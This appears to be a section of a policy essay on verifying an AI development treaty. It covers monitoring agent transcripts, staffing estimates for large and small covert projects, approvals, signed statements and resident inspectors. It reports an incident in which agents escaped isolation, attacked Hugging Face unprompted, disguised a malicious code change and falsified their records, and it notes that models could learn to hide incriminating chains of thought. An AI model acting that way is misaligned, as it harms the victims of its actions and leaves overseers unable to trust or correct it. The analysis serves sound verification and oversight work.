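Scher writes that the automation of research makes verification harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easier to hide than researchers, especially small models that run on ordinary computers, but monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

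Recording everything that human researchers type, say and think would be illegal in many countries, even if an employer could do it. OpenAI can record nearly all of this for an agent, and its plan after the Hugging Face attack includes closer monitoring of chains of thought. Inspectors could examine an agent's work at any hour without its consent, and nobody would need to protect its family. If an agent replaced a researcher, inspectors could therefore read work that they could otherwise only ask about.

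Chains of thought are particularly useful as evidence, but they may not stay so. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suspects this is partly because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. A developer that penalized incriminating thoughts in training might teach a model to stop writing them down.

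Monitoring AI agents also collects information about people. The transcripts include the instructions that employees gave, and if a model also serves customers, its logs will include their conversations. A security service could use these records to watch its own citizens, as it could with the software that records researchers' screens. Inspectors could limit the harm by keeping only the parts that concern a suspected violation.

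Companies would also have to give up a good deal of secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes an international report's finding that very little is publicly known about how developers use AI systems internally. It recommends sharing information about these systems with selected employees and government agencies. A treaty would have to extend that access to a body that includes rival governments.

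These advantages apply mainly to organisations that have already accepted monitoring, while the ease of copying and hiding AI systems helps covert projects.

| Evidence | At a declared organisation | At a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, code and logs | Inspectors can demand them and compare them with computing time | Available only through a spy, a defector, hacking or a raid |
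| Automated review | Possible if inspectors can check the reviewer | None |
| A model to question | The laboratory can be required to preserve one | Available only if someone steals or leaks the weights |
| An AI whistleblower | Inspectors can test the model and its channel | The owner can remove it or use another model |
| Traces on other people's systems | Possible | Possible if the agents reach the internet |

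Only the last kind of evidence can be gathered without access to the project. Hugging Face detected the intrusion from its own systems before OpenAI knew about it, so a covert project could be exposed in the same way if its agents misbehaved online. The misbehavior might still go unnoticed, as the Medicare access did for almost three months, and a victim might not be able to tell whose agents were responsible. A careful government would keep its agents off the internet, though this isolation might fail, as OpenAI's did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

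## The people an automated project would still need

Even if AI agents did all the research, people would still have to decide to start a covert project, and receive and use its results. Baker and colleagues think leaders, data-centre staff and overseers might remain. The project would also need people to buy and house the chips, arrange electricity, handle money and protect the secret. How many people this takes depends mainly on the number of chips.

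### A large project and a small one

One branch of *AI 2040* assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. A project of that size could already fit among the chips that outsiders cannot trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

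*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put it at about 150 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure closer to 100 MW. The large project would therefore need 500 to 750 MW, or somewhat less with newer chips that do more computation per watt. At 650 MW, it would cost $23 billion to $39 billion to build, based on the estimate of $35 billion to $60 billion for a 1,000 MW AI data centre in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

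Published figures on staff are scarcer. *Data Centers* (2026) reports a Brazilian consultancy's estimate that a 100 MW AI data centre would create 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. At the same ratios, a 650 MW project would create about 82,000 construction jobs and 12,000 permanent jobs. Both numbers are probably much too high for the site itself, because many of the jobs are at suppliers, the consultancy used an economic model rather than counting workers at real sites, and one of its two clients was a data-centre company. If a quarter of the construction jobs were on site, the project would have about 20,000 builders.

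Equipment failures give another way to estimate the permanent staff. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 500,000 chips would have about 240 a day. If each took a technician four hours, the project would need about 170 technicians. Software can work around some faults, so the true number may be lower. Adding electricians, cooling engineers, network staff and guards might bring the total to 1,000, which is a guess but seems more realistic than 12,000.

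The small project's 300 H100s would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices and draw 300 to 450 kilowatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 such chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside, so three containers in a warehouse would be enough. The cluster would have about one interruption a week, and one part-time technician could look after it.

### Who would remain, and what they would know

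The table lists the people each project would need. The figures for builders and site staff follow from the estimates above, and the others are assumptions.

| Role | Large project | Small project | What they would know | Possible innocent explanation | How a verifier could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 20 | 1 | The project's purpose and who ordered it | None | Interviews, intercepted messages |
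| Overseers of AI agents | 100 | 3 | The agents' goals and results | Permitted research, if the agents use a cover story | Interviews, whistleblower channels |
| Officials who receive results | 30 | 2 | What the project has achieved | A declared laboratory did the work | Interviews with officials, recruitment |
| Security officers | 50 | 2 | Names, sites and access rights | Protection of ordinary state secrets | Recruitment, defection |
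| Builders | 20,000 | 10 | The address, size and power supply | An ordinary data centre or factory | Contractors' records, casual contact |
| Technicians and site staff | 1,000 | 1 | The number of chips and how busy they are | Commercial computing | Employment records, equipment suppliers |
| Chip buyers | 50 | 1 | Sellers, quantities and delivery addresses | A commercial customer | Sellers' records, sting operations |
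| Power engineers | 100 | 2 | The load and when it began | A factory or cryptocurrency mine | Utility records |
| Finance staff | 30 | 1 | Who pays | A secret but permitted programme | Audits, bank records |

Leaders, overseers, officials and security officers would be the most likely to know that the work was forbidden. The large project would have about 200 of them, and the small one would have eight.

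Most of the other people could work on the project for years without suspecting anything. Power engineers, for example, are used to large customers that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. They note that a load of 100 kW is unremarkable among millions of mid-sized businesses, and a cold store could explain three or four times as much.

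A builder can expose a treaty violation without knowing about it. If a treaty required states to declare every large data centre, a verifier could check any site it heard about against the list. An electrician might mention to a friend, without knowingly breaking a confidence, that he had wired a huge computer building outside a certain town. If the verifier heard about the building and it was not on the list, that would be evidence of a violation.

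Companies leave similar traces. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identifies 856 organisations helping to build China's AI data centres. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has a reason to emphasise how much it can find, and China was not hiding most of this construction. Even so, a verifier with such a list could look for contractors that had stopped announcing work but were still hiring.

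Chip buyers are easier to approach directly because they have to contact sellers. Scher suggests sting operations in which investigators look for chip owners willing to rent or sell to a forbidden project. Investigators could also pose as sellers. A buyer who needed 500,000 chips would have to deal with many sellers and might eventually contact an investigator, but a government that needed only 300 could take them from one of its own universities instead of buying them.

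### How physical work exposes the large project

According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while work on the power grid takes 5 to 10 years. Suppose the large project has 20,000 builders for two years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of mentioning the site in a way that reaches the verifier. The chance that at least one does is 98 per cent. The small project might need ten movers and electricians for a month. At the same rate, the chance that one of them reveals it is about 1 in 12,000.

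The difference between the informed groups is smaller but still large. If each informed person had a 1 per cent chance per year of disclosing the project, the chance of at least one disclosure within three years would be over 99 per cent for a group of 200 and 21 per cent for a group of eight. If careful vetting cut the yearly rate to 0.1 per cent per person, the chance for the group of eight would fall to 2.4 per cent.

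Builders are also hard to control. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes construction jobs as mostly temporary and early in a project, and permanent jobs as fewer but typically better paid. A government can watch 1,000 well-paid employees and threaten their careers, but 20,000 builders soon move on to other sites, where they work with people who have never signed a secrecy agreement.

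A government could reduce this exposure by using existing buildings. It would probably have to if it began diverting chips only a year before an agreement, as the AI Futures Project's estimate of covert capacity assumes. If converting old sites took 2,000 workers six months, the chance that a worker revealed one would be only about 10 per cent. But the buildings' previous users would know what had been there, and few existing sites have hundreds of megawatts to spare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of covert power generation, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The large project would need several, along with trained crews and fuel.

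The project could also spread its chips across 500 sites with 1,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips would draw little more than 1 MW, and its air-cooled chillers would look like those on a hospital or hotel. But keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, so 500 sites would need 2,500 people instead of 1,000. Each site would have a fault only every two days or so, so visiting technicians could reduce that number. Each technician would then know the addresses of dozens of sites.

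Other forms of concealment also need more people. Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre built underground or disguised as another facility would probably involve more accomplices than an ordinary one. A government building an underwater centre would need one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, and Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps only 20 to 30 of these could install the necessary power cables.

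A large project could still stay secret for a while, particularly in a country where few foreigners travel and builders live on military bases. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities, even ones with 100,000 H100-equivalents. But automating the research would hardly change the number of builders, so they would remain as useful to a verifier as before.

### What 300 chips could achieve

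The small project matters only if it can do something dangerous, and people disagree about whether it could. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, 300 chips might be plenty, and restrictions on large data centres would not prevent superhuman AI. Another reader replies that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, though he gives no source for the figure. On that view, a small project would find many ideas but benefit little from them.

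A calculation in *Introducing Plan A* favours the second view. The AI Futures Project estimates that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, that share is 3 million, or 10,000 times as many as the small project has. But the article also warns that chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI system, it says, rivals who distrust each other can no longer rely on such a deal, because anyone could hide a few machines.

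If the small project used its chips as efficiently as Meta did, repeating just those 54 days of Llama 3's training would take eight years. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the project would need only about 11 months in 2026 to train a model as good as the one those 54 days produced in 2024. The gain would be smaller if the best new methods work mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

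The project could violate the 2025 draft treaty much sooner. The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need two years for such a run, so 300 would need about six weeks. The same 300 chips could also run a stolen or hidden model. In the earlier example of a state that dismissed its researchers, eight H100s could run 50 agents. At that rate, half of the 300 could run about 940 agents, leaving 150 for experiments.

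The small project would probably not match a leading laboratory soon, but it could do a lot of restricted research. Its best results might be useful only on a larger cluster. Moving to one would again require builders, suppliers and power engineers, unless the government could disguise the work as a permitted training run on a declared cluster.

### Requiring people to approve research

A treaty could try to stop the number of informed people from falling so low, for example by requiring a named person to approve each important research step before AI agents carry it out. Baker and colleagues mention required human oversight as a reason people might stay involved, but they do not work out such a rule.

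Suppose a declared laboratory runs 20,000 agents a week and a person must approve each agent's task. The laboratory would need 83 full-time approvers if each approval took ten minutes, but only three if each took 20 seconds. It would have a strong incentive to choose the faster pace, especially if its rivals did, and the approvers would then know almost nothing about the research.

Approvers may also let through something they should have stopped, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they saw a warning sign before the Hugging Face attack. An agent gave its malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and anyone who read only that description would have had no reason to reject the change.

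A better rule would require approval for fewer steps, such as a new research goal, an unfamiliar training method or a run above a certain size. If the laboratory had 200 such decisions a week and spent an hour on each, it would need five approvers, and they might understand what they signed. Inspectors could test the approvers by secretly adding forbidden proposals to the queue. If the approvers accepted most of these, the inspectors would know that approval had become a formality. The test would work only if the proposals looked realistic and nobody warned the approvers.

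The delay would also hold up permitted work. A medical laboratory might have thousands of idle chips while it waited for a signature. Scher's proposal to register research plans in advance has the same drawback, and he notes that existing reviews of clinical trials and research on human subjects are slow. He expects automated review to be much faster, but it would involve fewer people. Registration would, however, make it hard for a laboratory to claim that it misunderstood the rules if inspectors found restricted research that nobody had registered.

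### Signed statements from employees

Scher also suggests that laboratories periodically submit statements in which five or more employees from different divisions attest that no restricted research is under way or planned. He models this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the heads of American companies must personally certify financial reports and can face criminal penalties for false ones. Such statements would cost very little, but he thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

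Signed statements would mainly serve to force a choice on employees who would never contact a verifier on their own. If five people sign each quarter, they give 20 signatures a year. Suppose all five know of a violation and each has a 5 per cent chance each time of refusing to sign or resigning first. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 64 per cent. If employees at innocent laboratories refuse 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because they dislike the legal risk, the chance there is 18 per cent. A refusal would be 3.5 times as likely at a guilty laboratory, which would justify some questions but not an accusation.

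In an automated laboratory, all five might honestly sign a false statement because they did not know what the agents had done. The verifier should ask each person to certify something they know firsthand. A technician could certify the number of chips, a finance manager the sources of funding, and a security officer the list of people with access. The verifier should also choose the signatories, because the laboratory would otherwise pick its most loyal or least informed staff.

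Criminal penalties would not deter someone whose own government had ordered the violation. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly declare restricted research a serious offence even when a superior orders it. He cites the CIA director James Schlesinger, who in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. Their reports filled nearly 700 pages, so officials may disclose a lot when their own director asks. A leader secretly running a forbidden project could make such a declaration without meaning it, but subordinates might still take it seriously.

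### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher cites them as a precedent for stationing auditors inside selected AI organisations. An inspector who spent every day at a laboratory would learn who normally worked there and might notice things a visiting team could easily miss, such as a senior engineer being away two days a week or a truck taking away servers at night.

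Inspectors who are always on site can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, even though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors there. Forbidden research would be harder to see than corrosion, because it looks like any other program running on the same machines, so resident inspectors would also need access to the AI agents' logs.

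The cost of inspectors would be modest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, many of which do not specialise in AI. Keeping one inspector on duty at each around the clock would take about 2,500 people. If each earned $130,000, the top of the range for inspectors at existing international agencies, their pay would total $325 million a year. Running a single 1,000 MW AI data centre costs about $1 billion a year. Governments would probably object more to having foreign inspectors permanently inside their most valuable companies than to the cost.

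None of these rules would bind a covert project directly, because nobody would register its experiments, sign its statements or admit an inspector. But if the rules made declared laboratories hard to misuse, a government would have to set up a separate organisation with its own buildings, suppliers and staff, and each of these would add to the risk of exposure. The large project could need thousands more people as a result, though the small one might need only a warehouse and a technician.

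Requiring models to report violations might add one more person to those a covert project needs. The project could remove this behaviour, but Baker and colleagues point out that somebody would have to remove it, and that person could become a whistleblower. The benefit would disappear if the project already had a model that could modify the others and would not refuse to.

### Robots, sealed machines and AI managers

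Robots could eventually replace technicians and some builders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. For a government spending $23 billion on a secret data centre, the hourly rate would matter far less than whether a robot could find a faulty cable among thousands, pull it out without disturbing its neighbours and clean the connector. Teague and colleagues treat such repairs as hands-on work, and expect serious delays in a large underwater training run because people could not reach the equipment.

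A small project may not need robots, because it can leave broken equipment unrepaired. Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel capsule and left it on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and having nobody inside to bump into things or pull out cables. The capsule contained no graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, so an AI cluster would probably do worse. But even if the small project lost 10 per cent of its chips each year and repaired none, it would still have about 240 of its 300 after two years.

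A verifier would lose more if AI replaced the managers, because managers know the project's purpose. Forethought argues that rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and that advanced AI could let them replace those people with systems loyal to one person. A head of state might then set a research goal and receive the results directly without telling any official. AI agents could also place orders with suppliers and keep the accounts, although a bank or landlord would usually still want a human signature.

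The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can already organise themselves to some extent without any person in charge. But those agents attacked without orders, and some falsified their records, so a ruler who relied on such agents alone could not be sure that they were working on the assigned goal or reporting their results honestly. It would be safer for the ruler to keep a few competent people to check the agents' work, but those people would have to know what the project was for.
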